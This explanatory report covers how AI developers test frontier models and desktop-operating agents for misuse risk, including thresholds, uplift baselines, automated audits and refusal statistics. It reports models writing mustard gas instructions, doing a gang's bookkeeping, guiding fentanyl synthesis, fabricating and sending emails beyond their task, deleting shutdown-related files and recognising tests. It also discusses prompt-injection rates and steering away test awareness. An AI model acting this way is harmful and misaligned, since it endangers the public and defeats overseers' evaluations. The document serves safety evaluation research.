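# How AI developers test whether frontier models and computer-operating agents help with chemical, biological and other serious harms

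## What developers test for before a release, and the terms they use

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, test them for dangerous uses before release and often again afterwards. Some of this testing covers misuse, meaning harm that a person sets out to do with a model's help, as opposed to harm that the model starts itself. Chemical and biological weapons receive close attention because one successful attack could injure or kill far more people than most crimes do. Three of the largest developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google (Gemini). Anthropic and OpenAI publish their results in system cards, the long documents that accompany each new model, and Google publishes comparable reports.

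Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, places the model below the company's next danger threshold for weapons, even though Opus 4.6 and its predecessor had knowingly given small amounts of help with chemical weapons and other serious crimes in tests on a simulated desktop. These findings can both be true because they concern different questions.

### Willingness, quality and outside barriers

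A propensity test measures whether a model will help with harmful requests. Testers send it such requests and record what it does, and the share it declines is its refusal rate. A capability test measures how good the model's help is, assuming the model gives it. Tests of external safeguards check whether anything outside the model would stop that help from reaching the user. These safeguards are classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content), monitoring, and checks on who holds an account.

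A harmless example shows the difference between a model's willingness, its capability and the safeguards around it. Suppose a school gives its pupils a writing assistant and forbids it to write graded essays, but a pupil asks for one anyway. If the assistant agrees and writes a poor essay, it is willing but not capable. It might instead decline, even though it could have written a very good one. Or it might write the very good essay, only for the school's filter to delete the text before the pupil sees it. A teacher who checked only what reached the pupils would find no essay in that last case and might conclude that the assistant follows the rules, even though the essay would reach the pupil if the filter failed once.

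The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations before its release on November 17, 2026. SecureBio reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that a version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on one hazardous biology task. A version that kept its trained refusals but ran without classifiers declined only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models in the same configuration had declined all of them. With full production safeguards, blocks outside the model stopped every request. Testing only the finished product would therefore have produced a perfect score without showing how rarely the model itself refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. SecureBio says the model's own refusals matter because people may find ways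 around classifiers, and developers switch them off for some trusted customers.

Refusals also make capability harder to measure, because a model scores nothing on a question it declines. Developers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without the safety training that teaches refusal. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots (saved versions from different points in training), several snapshots with broad safety training, and the release candidate. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic included all their scores in its assessment. Many of its published figures for dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest. By design, these figures can exceed what a customer would get from the product.

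Underestimating a model's capability is harder to rule out than overestimating it, because testers have limited time and users may later find better ways to draw out what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on capability.

### Uplift and the baseline

A good answer from a model matters less if the same answer was already a short search away. For this reason developers frame danger in terms of uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with the model and what the same kind of person achieves with a stated baseline of other tools and knowledge:

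uplift = result with the model − result with the baseline

If a pupil would score 60 out of 100 with textbooks and a search engine, 75 with a 2023 chatbot and 80 with the new assistant, the same assistant gives an uplift of 20 marks over the search engine and 5 over the older chatbot. Uplift also depends on the person, because a pupil who would score 78 unaided has little to gain. Uplift figures from published studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert and in what they let the comparison group use.

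Companies measure uplift against different baselines. In February 2026 Anthropic compared its models with the tools available in 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, keeps 2023 as the baseline year for new kinds of weapon, and a footnote gives the example of a world with nothing better than that year's best AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without any generative AI.

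All of these baselines are fixed, and there is a good argument for that. If a developer compared each new model with the one before it, every release might show a small uplift while the total help available to a novice kept growing. Comparison with a fixed baseline captures that total, but it doesn't show how much one release adds to what a person could already get from a competitor. Google may consider this later, when it decides whether a release's remaining risk is acceptable, by taking into account that other public models have the same capability and weaker protections. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's own contribution to the overall danger is relatively small. Readers therefore need to know which baseline a developer used to interpret a claim of "little uplift".

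### Models that operate a computer

In a chat, an AI model answers in text, and a tester can read the answer to judge whether the model helped. An agent carries out a task in many steps. Some agents type commands, run programs and read the text that comes back. A graphical user interface (GUI) agent operates a computer as a person does, by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. One product can do both. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the agent it launched in July 2025 had a remote visual browser and a terminal, the window in which a user types commands.

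A GUI agent produces a series of clicks and keystrokes, along with any files it creates, changes or sends, so there may be no single answer to grade. The request may also leave out the purpose of the task. If the pupil types only "please finish the document I have open", and the heading on the open page identifies it as a closed-book exam, someone who reviewed only the typed words would find nothing to object to. To judge whether the agent knew what it was doing, the tester has to look at what was on the screen at each step. The agent might also fill in half the exam before it notices the heading and stops, and a simple count of refusals would not capture this well.

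Results from text settings may not carry over to agents that work through a graphical user interface (GUI). In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Anthropic (2026) reports how often these attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its test results. Attackers with 15 attempts had a 0.2% chance of success when the model was coding, 4.0% when it used other software tools and 24.4% when it worked through a GUI. These figures do not measure misuse, because the user is the victim of prompt injection, but they are a reason to test GUI agents separately. Anthropic has separate tests for malicious use of its coding agent and for malicious computer use.

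### The danger thresholds

Each of the three companies has defined levels of capability at which it calls for stronger protections. Anthropic's terms changed during 2026. In February it still used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of protections. "ASL-3" is strictly a name for safeguards, though people also use it for the capability that makes them necessary, which Anthropic set out in its October 2024 policy. The next capability level was CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which Anthropic (2026) describes in the policy's version history. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections and found that the model did not cross CBRN-4. The company has since moved to two categories that leave out radiological and nuclear weapons: CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

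The table gives the operative words of each definition in quotation marks and links them with paraphrase.

| Level | Wording | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold behind ASL-3 (in use in February 2026) | The model "can meaningfully assist" someone with a basic technical background in making or using CBRN weapons | Tools available in 2023 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (in use in February 2026) | Capabilities that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" | Tools available in 2023 |
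| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026 text) | "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a first degree in science, to "create/obtain and deploy chemical and/or biological weapons" that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None in the definition |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (July 2026 text) | The model "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now forms the main barrier to novel weapons; with it, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise mean "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists" | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
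| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so that they can "create known biological or chemical threats" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, once connected to equipment, it can "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a regulated or new biological threat "without human intervention" | None in the definition |
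| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 (a "critical capability level") | "Provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", and the outcome is "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Google, CBRN tracked level (a lower tier, new in April 2026) | Uplift to the same actors that creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | No generative AI |

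CB-1 and High are similar in that both concern a person with some technical training and a weapon that already exists. CB-2 and Critical concern experts and new weapons, although Critical also covers a model that does all the work unaided. Google's levels are harder to compare with the others because they depend on "reference scenarios". In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it picks these scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It described the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is little history to go on.

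These definitions concern harm on a very large scale. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's definition for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A plan to poison a handful of people could fall short of most of these definitions, even though it would be a grave crime and any help with it would be a serious failure of the model. OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be worse, and it uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. A rating of High "for biology and chemistry" may therefore rest on little direct evidence about chemistry.

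Anthropic has changed its upper threshold more than once. CBRN-4 covered uplift to state programmes. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an early version of CB-2 referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a test of whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it appears to be more than that. A model that greatly sped up an expert team but couldn't replace a world-leading specialist could have met the earlier wording, but might not meet the current one.

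OpenAI's definitions have changed less so far. The company repeated them almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3 in its Frontier Governance Framework. They may still change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its models came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

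Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI requires robust safeguards before the external release of a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached the critical level. Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for CB-1, and to extending them to a wider set of uses for CB-2. It recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting them alone.

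The lower thresholds no longer separate one leading model from another. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even the small Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and places all of them below CB-2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports a High biological and chemical rating for both GPT-6.2 models. A company may assign such a rating as a precaution, without proof that the model has the capability. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent in 2025, when it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

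### Who runs the tests

Company staff do most of the testing. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams for biology, cyberattacks and AI research wrote up their findings, and a separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, critiqued the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then decided which protections the model needed. At OpenAI, senior staff on the Safety Advisory Group make recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

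The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Companies also contract outside experts for red teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and recruit volunteers or paid participants for uplift trials. This work is expensive, and companies don't do it for every model. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5 for weapons capabilities because the model was not at the frontier. Independent organisations such as SecureBio test some models before release with their own methods. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26, 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch.

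Government institutes also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, took part in biological red teaming of Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes work by the UK institute, which covered that model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, but not weapons. Under all three frameworks, the company, not the institutes, decides whether a model goes on sale.

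## Automated investigations of a model operating a simulated desktop

Anthropic found the help with chemical weapons and other serious crimes by having one model investigate another. Its researchers read hundreds or thousands of Opus 4.6 transcripts, but the tests produced tens or hundreds of thousands, so models did most of the searching and much of the first reading. The desktop findings came from a small pilot that Anthropic ran alongside its main exercise, which it calls an automated behavioral audit.

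### How the audit works

An auditor agent plays the user and investigates another model, the target. The auditor starts from an instruction describing a topic or situation of concern and works out the details itself. It writes the user's messages and the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before a conversation begins. It can also invent tools for the target and make up their results. When one approach doesn't work, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another, so a single investigation may contain a few dozen separate conversations.

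For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 as the auditor, because a model with ordinary safety training might refuse to play a criminal. A classifier filtered out moves that would have made a simulated user or tool needlessly unrealistic. The same helpful-only model then read each transcript and scored it on more than twenty measures. One measure is cooperation with human misuse. Another, misaligned behavior, is a catch-all that also counts harm the target starts itself.

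The researchers wrote about 770 starting instructions, and the auditor pursued each one three times, for a total of about 2,400 investigations and around 100,000 queries. For each measure, Anthropic publishes an average over all the investigations, which mixes how severe the failures were with how often they happened. Customers send a released model far more than 100,000 queries, and Anthropic accepts that an audit of this size will inevitably miss some very rare failures.

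A fixed test, such as Anthropic's set of 112 harmful computer tasks, gives every model the same requests. An automated auditor adapts to the model's answers, so it can find failures that nobody thought to test for. The drawback is that each model faces a somewhat different conversation.

Anthropic has checked the method on models it trained to sabotage the company. The audit identified them, but only with a human reviewer reading the transcripts, because scores alone couldn't always separate a dangerous model from a merely unreliable one. Anthropic left the desktop pilot out of its scores, so the desktop findings are also based on individual transcripts.

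### The desktop pilot

For the pilot, Anthropic let the auditor give the target a sandbox, a computer that cannot affect anything outside itself. The sandbox had a graphical desktop and common applications, including a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The auditor could alter the sandbox through the command line, for example by planting files it had written. The target used real applications in the pilot, and only the user and the planted material were fictional. In the main audit, the target's tools were also imaginary, and the auditor invented their output.

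In one of two cases Anthropic described, the auditor got Opus 4.6 to write, in an Excel spreadsheet, detailed instructions for producing mustard gas. In the other, the model worked on an accounting spreadsheet for what the scenario strongly implied was a gang engaged in heinous crimes. Anthropic saw some kinds of misuse in the pilot that were absent or much rarer when the model worked only in text. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same environment, so the weakness already existed in a model on sale.

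The two cases are different kinds of failure. Instructions for a chemical weapon are harmful in almost anyone's hands, and a model can recognise them from the subject alone. Bookkeeping is harmless in itself but was wrong here because of the client, so the model had to connect the task with what the surrounding material implied about that client.

Anthropic inferred that its standard alignment training, which includes teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, is probably less effective in GUI settings. It also gave Opus 4.5 access to internal reports and test results and had it assess Opus 4.6. According to that assessment, Opus 4.6 had learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation but had not fully carried this over to tool use. Anthropic called the assessment largely fair, though it does not trust Claude as an independent authority on such questions.

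A separate experiment gives this inference some indirect support. Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 desktop tasks that they had made impossible, such as forwarding an email that was not in the inbox. Opus 4.6 should have told the user, but it frequently found a way around the problem instead, and sometimes wrote the missing email itself and sent it. Instructions could partly curb this sort of overreach in coding work, but on the desktop Opus 4.6 continued even when the system prompt discouraged it. Although this harm starts with the model rather than with misuse, in both cases a restraint that worked elsewhere was weaker on the desktop.

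### How much two cases can show

Anthropic did not publish the number of investigations in the pilot, the share that ended in harmful help, or the results for text-only versions of the same scenarios. It also withheld the transcripts, which is understandable given what the first one contains. The two cases are examples, and there may have been others.

Without the total number of investigations, nobody outside the company can work out a failure rate. Two failures would be 10% of 20 investigations but 0.4% of 500. Even a known rate would describe only the scenarios that Anthropic chose to provoke bad behaviour, not how often ordinary users, or even ordinary criminals, get harmful help from the product.

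The two cases are more informative when compared with the text results, because the main audit was large and the pilot small. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain failure occurred once in every 1,000 text investigations and that the desktop made no difference. The chance of seeing it at least twice in a pilot of 50 would be about 0.1%. Failures that appear in a small pilot but rarely or never in a large audit are therefore some evidence that the setting matters. This evidence is weaker if the pilot concentrated on misuse while the main audit covered many topics, and Anthropic has not said how the two compared.

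The pilot shows that two models sold by Anthropic would sometimes help with grave crimes on a desktop. It gives fair reason to suspect that they helped more readily there than in text, but it does not estimate how often they helped. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical reading of the Opus 4.6 card, calls the finding a "GUI collapse", which is too strong for two cases from an unknown number of attempts. The evidence better supports the paper's narrower point that refusals learned in one setting do not reliably carry over to another.

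The assessment also left out external safeguards, so it cannot show whether a classifier would have blocked the mustard gas instructions before a real customer received them. These safeguards are less likely to protect against cases like the gang's accounts. In the system card for the related model Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic describes them as meant for the highest-stakes misuse, especially biological weapons that could cause a pandemic.

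### Failures in text, and other companies' models

In rare text-only conversations, Opus 4.6 also gave significant help with making explosives, obtaining materials for them, or synthesising illegal drugs such as fentanyl and methamphetamine. Anthropic's staff found these conversations when they read the transcripts from the main audit that had scored worst for misuse. For at least some crimes, then, the difference between the model's behaviour in text and on the desktop is one of degree.

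A follow-up investigation found similar results. Anthropic ran twenty auditors in parallel, pooled their findings, had a model propose twenty new directions, and repeated this process about fifty times. Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help with making controlled drugs, but it occasionally complied with indirect requests for the same help. In one transcript, the model identified the product as fentanyl in its written reasoning but still gave detailed guidance.

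That transcript also shows how a reader can tell that a model acted "knowingly". If the model's own reasoning identifies the drug, the reader can rule out a misunderstanding of the request. Anthropic also uses "knowingly" for the desktop cases in its summary of the findings, but it did not publish the reasoning behind them, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

Anthropic compared Claude with other companies' models using Petri, an open-source package that works much like its internal audit but has a smaller, public set of scenarios. Anthropic ran 362 investigations on each model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as auditors. Three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every transcript, and Anthropic averaged their scores. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 ranked at or near the top on the safety measures, which include cooperation with misuse.

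Averaging scores from three companies' models reduces the risk that a scorer favours models from its own company. But the comparison has little bearing on the desktop problem, because Petri's users and tools are all simulated, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A model could do very well on Petri and still have the weakness that the pilot exposed. The pilot covered only Claude models, so it cannot show whether GPT or Gemini models had the same problem. Claude models also showed more awareness of being tested than their competitors did, which may have improved their scores.

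### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

The most serious threat to this kind of evidence is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A model that suspects a test may refuse a request it would accept from a real user. The simplest check is to count how often the model mentions that it may be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

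The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 was better than two older models at recognising tests but mentioned them less often, in results that Anthropic included in the system card. The institute was testing whether the model would sabotage safety research, not whether it would assist misuse. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5. When the institute asked directly which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was correct 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. When shown a single test, Opus 4.6 recognised it as one 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 15% for the two older models.

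Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of early versions of Opus 4.6, but the model's output often included statements that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

Whether this awareness changes behaviour is a separate question, and Anthropic tried to answer it by weakening the awareness from inside. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for two nearly identical prompts. One described the model as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other described it as simply having a conversation. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other leaves a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test":

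direction = activations for the test prompt − activations for the conversation prompt

They scaled this direction to the usual size of the model's activations and subtracted a tenth of it while the model worked:

adjusted activations = activations − 0.1 × scaled direction

They could subtract roughly a tenth before the model's output began to degrade. They also tried three other directions related to testing or fiction, and several controls built from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. The controls were meant to detect any change caused merely by altering the numbers.

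The direction described above had a clear effect in the audit. Opus 4.6 talked less about being in a test and behaved moderately worse, with the largest increases in cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful system prompts. The adjusted model misbehaved more than ordinary Opus 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5. The other directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

Anthropic offers two interpretations of this, and the results fit both. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the audit suggests. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal, and the experiment only removed a useful habit. The adjustment also did not remove all awareness of being tested. In a separate blackmail scenario, the researchers used a tool that translates activations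 into words and found signs of unspoken awareness at very high rates. These rates fell substantially after the adjustment but remained fairly high.

In the desktop pilot, this kind of awareness would mostly hide failures. The two cases still count whether or not the model was suspicious, but the sessions in which it refused are less reassuring. Awareness might also explain part of the gap between desktop and text. If real applications made the scenario more convincing, Opus 4.6 might have been less guarded, even if its training carried over reasonably well. Anthropic reports the adjustment experiment for the main audit but not for the pilot, so this remains a guess.

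Suspecting that a scenario is fake could also make a model more willing to do harmful things. In other tests, Opus 4.6 had preferentially deleted files about shutting down AI systems, and Anthropic's analysis of its internals suggested that it may have believed the files were fake. If it also believed the gang's spreadsheet was fake, its help is weaker evidence of what it would do for a real gang.

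Later models have also shown awareness of being tested. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about evaluation than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributes mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrases them. According to the same system card, outside testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to tell records of real use from imitations made in a test setup. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced significantly more awareness than earlier models, and that Mythos 5 had significant awareness that it did not always put into words. Opus 5, released in July 2026, voiced suspicion less often than any of its immediate predecessors, and Anthropic does not know why.

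Measurements of evaluation awareness can disagree. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that Anthropic found more spoken awareness in that model than in other recent models, while Petri's results suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that its evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic had earlier audited Mythos Preview with two different Claude models as auditor and scorer, and saw no sign that either favoured itself. This is good evidence against favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a blind spot that all Claude models share.

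### Later versions of the desktop audit

Anthropic first repeated the desktop investigations with Sonnet 4.6, again in a small set. It found that the model completed simple spreadsheet tasks that were clearly connected with hacking, organ theft and human trafficking, though it would refuse the same tasks outside a GUI. This is closer to a direct comparison than anything published about the Opus 4.6 pilot, but Anthropic again published no numbers.

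Sonnet 4.6 also made the opposite mistake, refusing to work on a company's password-protected personnel files even though the user had supplied the password. Anthropic called its behaviour on the desktop "noticeably more erratic" than in other settings. Since the model refused this task, the problem seems to be that it judges requests less well on a desktop, not simply that it is more willing to comply there.

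With Mythos Preview, Anthropic moved desktop sessions into the main audit and gave them their own score, called "misaligned behavior in GUI". It kept the score for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Model | Starting scenarios | Investigations | Desktop sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about 770 | about 2,400 | Separate pilot, outside the scores |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 820 | about 3,280 | Separate pilot, no figures published |
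| Mythos Preview | about 1,150 | about 2,300 | In the main audit, with their own score |
| Opus 4.8 | about 1,300 | about 2,600 | In the main audit, with their own score |
| Opus 5 | about 1,600 | about 3,200 | In the main audit, with their own score |

The investigations in the table cover every topic and setting, so readers cannot tell how many sessions used a desktop. The totals also do not measure difficulty. Anthropic revises its scenarios and grading for each generation, and Mythos Preview was far better as the auditor than earlier models at drawing out bad behaviour. Scores from different system cards therefore cannot be compared, and each card has to retest the older models under the new conditions.

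On these terms, the trend was mostly good. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview improved on essentially all its safety and alignment measures, often by a lot. The most harmful behaviour Anthropic found involved sexual content, political astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigning) and help with making illegal drugs. Opus 4.8 was also much harder to misuse than earlier comparable models, but Anthropic found that it occasionally participated substantially in simulated users' efforts to develop biological, autonomous or improvised weapons. Anthropic said that external safeguards focus on these areas. These cases came from the whole audit, and Anthropic does not say whether any of them happened on a simulated desktop.

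Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in its comparison, and Anthropic reported no significant worsening on any of the misuse and misalignment measures, including the desktop score. The audit now also has separate scores for help with chemical weapons, biological weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, so a case like the mustard gas spreadsheet is no longer hidden in a general average. But Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour.

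The desktop score does not show whether the gap between desktop and text has closed, because it compares models with one another on the desktop. Anthropic also warns that the absolute values are often difficult to interpret because they depend on the mix of scenarios. The score combines misuse with harm that the model initiates, so a model that stopped fabricating emails could score better while remaining just as willing to do a gang's bookkeeping.

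## Refusal rates on fixed sets of harmful computer tasks

Besides running automated audits, developers write a fixed set of harmful tasks, give every model the same set in a sandbox, and count how many tasks each model declines. The results are easier to compare between models than those of an audit.

A refusal rate on its own favours a model that refuses everything, so many testers add a list of legitimate tasks that resemble the harmful ones. For the school's writing assistant, the harmful list might contain 100 requests to write a graded essay, and the legitimate list 100 requests to explain how to plan one. The gap between the two refusal rates shows how well the assistant tells the lists apart:

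separation = share of harmful tasks refused − share of legitimate tasks refused

An assistant that refused every request, or none, would have a separation of zero. Suppose one assistant refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 25 of the legitimate ones, while another refuses 75 and 5. Both have a separation of 70 points. The first assistant is no better than the second at recognising a graded essay. It refuses more requests of both kinds, which the school may or may not prefer.

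*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, applies the same idea to AI models in general. Its index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether a model's refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

An agent that accepts a harmful task may still fail at it, for example by clicking the wrong button. Such a failure isn't counted as a refusal, which requires an explicit objection. Testers who record only refusals can't tell how much harm the agent did in the tasks it accepted.

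### Anthropic's 112 computer tasks

For its February 2026 assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used 112 harmful tasks in three areas: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, the creation and distribution of harmful content, and scaled abuse (abuse carried out in bulk). The model could work through a GUI or a command line. Anthropic ran each task once with standard thinking and once with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before acting, for a total of 224 attempts per model. All attempts ran without external safeguards.

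Opus 4.6 refused 88.34% of the time and Opus 4.5 refused 88.39%. The rate was 86.08% for Sonnet 4.5 and 77.68% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four models.

Among the tasks that Opus 4.6 refused, Anthropic singled out mass-playing content, automatically "liking" videos, and posting invented customer testimonials across review sites. These are real abuses, but they are far less serious than helping someone make a weapon. A refusal rate counts every task equally, so agreeing to inflate a video's popularity lowers a model's refusal rate as much as agreeing to spy on someone.

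Opus 4.6's 88% refusal rate is compatible with the desktop pilot, in which the same model helped with mustard gas and a gang's accounts. The model did not refuse about 26 of the 224 attempts, or roughly one in nine. The test also could not have revealed a weakness on chemical weapons, because they were not among its three risk areas. Anthropic named surveillance, data collection and scaled abuse as strengths of the model but did not mention harmful content. More of the failures may have fallen in that area, which is also the closest of the three to the mustard gas case.

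The pilot's auditor could also keep looking for a failure, whereas the fixed test gave the model a set task. Both methods showed Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to be about equally willing to help with misuse on a computer.

The fixed test does not show whether models refuse less often on a desktop than in text, because Anthropic did not publish results for the same 112 tasks in ordinary conversation and its figure combines GUI work with command-line work. A model could refuse nearly everything on the command line and much less through the GUI, and the combined figure would not show the difference.

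### How precise the rates are

Opus 4.5's rate corresponds to 198 refusals in 224 attempts. A different set of 112 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. If all 224 attempts were independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, would be:

standard error = √(0.884 × 0.116 ÷ 224) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 84% to 93%.

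The true uncertainty is larger because the attempts were not independent. Each task appeared twice, and a model that refuses a task with standard thinking will probably refuse it with extended thinking too. If the two attempts always had the same outcome, the test would have only 112 independent results, and the interval would run from about 82% to 94%. The correct interval is narrower than this but wider than one that treats every attempt as independent.

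| Model | Refusal rate | 95% interval if all 224 attempts were independent | 95% interval if paired attempts always agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.34% | 84% to 93% | 82% to 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.39% | 84% to 93% | 82% to 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.08% | 82% to 91% | 80% to 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.68% | 72% to 83% | 70% to 85% |

The 0.05-point difference between the two Opus models is therefore meaningless, since a single attempt changes the rate by about 0.45 points. No whole number of refusals in 224 attempts gives 88.34%, but 197 refusals in 223 attempts does, so Anthropic may have excluded one attempt. Sonnet 4.5's rate is about two points lower, which could easily be chance. Haiku 4.5's rate is 10.7 points below Opus 4.5's, and the 95% interval for that difference stays above zero even under the less favourable assumption, so the smaller model probably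 does refuse less often.

These intervals account only for chance variation. Anthropic chose the tasks to represent particular abuses rather than sampling at random from what criminals ask for. A larger test of the same kind would narrow the intervals but would not measure how the model handles requests for help with chemical weapons.

### Coding agents and legitimate security work

Anthropic ran two similar tests on coding agents. One dates from the first Claude 4 models and uses 150 malicious coding requests. The other tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, with 49 malicious prompts on topics such as malware, attacks that knock websites offline, and software for monitoring people without their consent. It also includes 61 prompts that Claude Code should help with, some harmless and others "dual-use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Examples include checking a website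 for vulnerabilities and analysing the results of a penetration test, an attack that an organisation commissions to find its own weaknesses. Anthropic ran each Claude Code prompt ten times.

It then repeated the Claude Code test with added instructions in the system prompt and a reminder, each time the model read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious.

| Model | 150 coding requests: refused | Claude Code, malicious: refused | The same, with prompting measures | Claude Code, legitimate: success | The same, with prompting measures |
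|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |

Opus 4.6 refused all but one of the 150 coding requests, yet it failed to refuse about one in six attempts in Claude Code. A refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the list of requests. Anthropic calls the 150-request test saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets close to a perfect score, so the test can reveal a sudden decline but not much else. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures, because a model that failed on 2% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 150.

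The Claude Code results also show why the legitimate list matters. Sonnet 4.5 refused the fewest malicious prompts but helped most with legitimate ones, as one would expect from a generally permissive model. Haiku 4.5 refused malicious prompts less often than either Opus model and also succeeded less often with legitimate work.

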